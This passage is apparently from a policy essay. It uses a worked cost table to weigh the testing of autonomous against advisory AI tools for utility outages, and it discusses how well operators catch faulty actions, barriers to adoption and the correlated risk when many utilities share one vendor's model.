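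A common reply to the objection is to scale the duties to what the software can do on its own. To see how this changes the balance, suppose a hypothetical tool would prevent $10 million of outage damage a year, so delaying it six months for testing would allow $5 million of damage. There is a 10% chance that the tool has a fault that would cause a $100 million outage, and testing would have a 70% chance of finding that fault.

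| How the company uses the tool | Expected damage without testing | Damage that testing prevents | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts by itself | $10 million | $7 million | $5 million |
| It advises operators, who stop four out of five faulty actions | $2 million | $1.4 million | $5 million |

The six-month test is worthwhile only if the tool acts by itself. If it only gives advice, a shorter test would be better, or the company could let operators use the tool during the test.

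This holds only if operators stop four out of five faulty actions. If they approve nearly everything, the second row is almost the same as the first. A regulator should therefore ask how often operators rejected bad recommendations in tests, rather than rely on the word "advisory".

Factors other than delay also hold these tools back. Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use, so better records might speed up adoption. Jones and colleagues cite a cross-industry figure that 95% of organisations see little or no measurable return on their AI investments. They blame most failures on a poor match between the tool and what the organisation needs or can do, which removing legal duties would not fix.

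Scaling duties to each installation can miss the combined risk when many companies use the same software. A forecasting model might rate as low-consequence at one small utility. But if 200 utilities buy it and an update makes it underestimate demand, all of them could run short on the same evening. Regulators could find shared software by comparing the vendors in inventories like New York's, if other states collect the same information.
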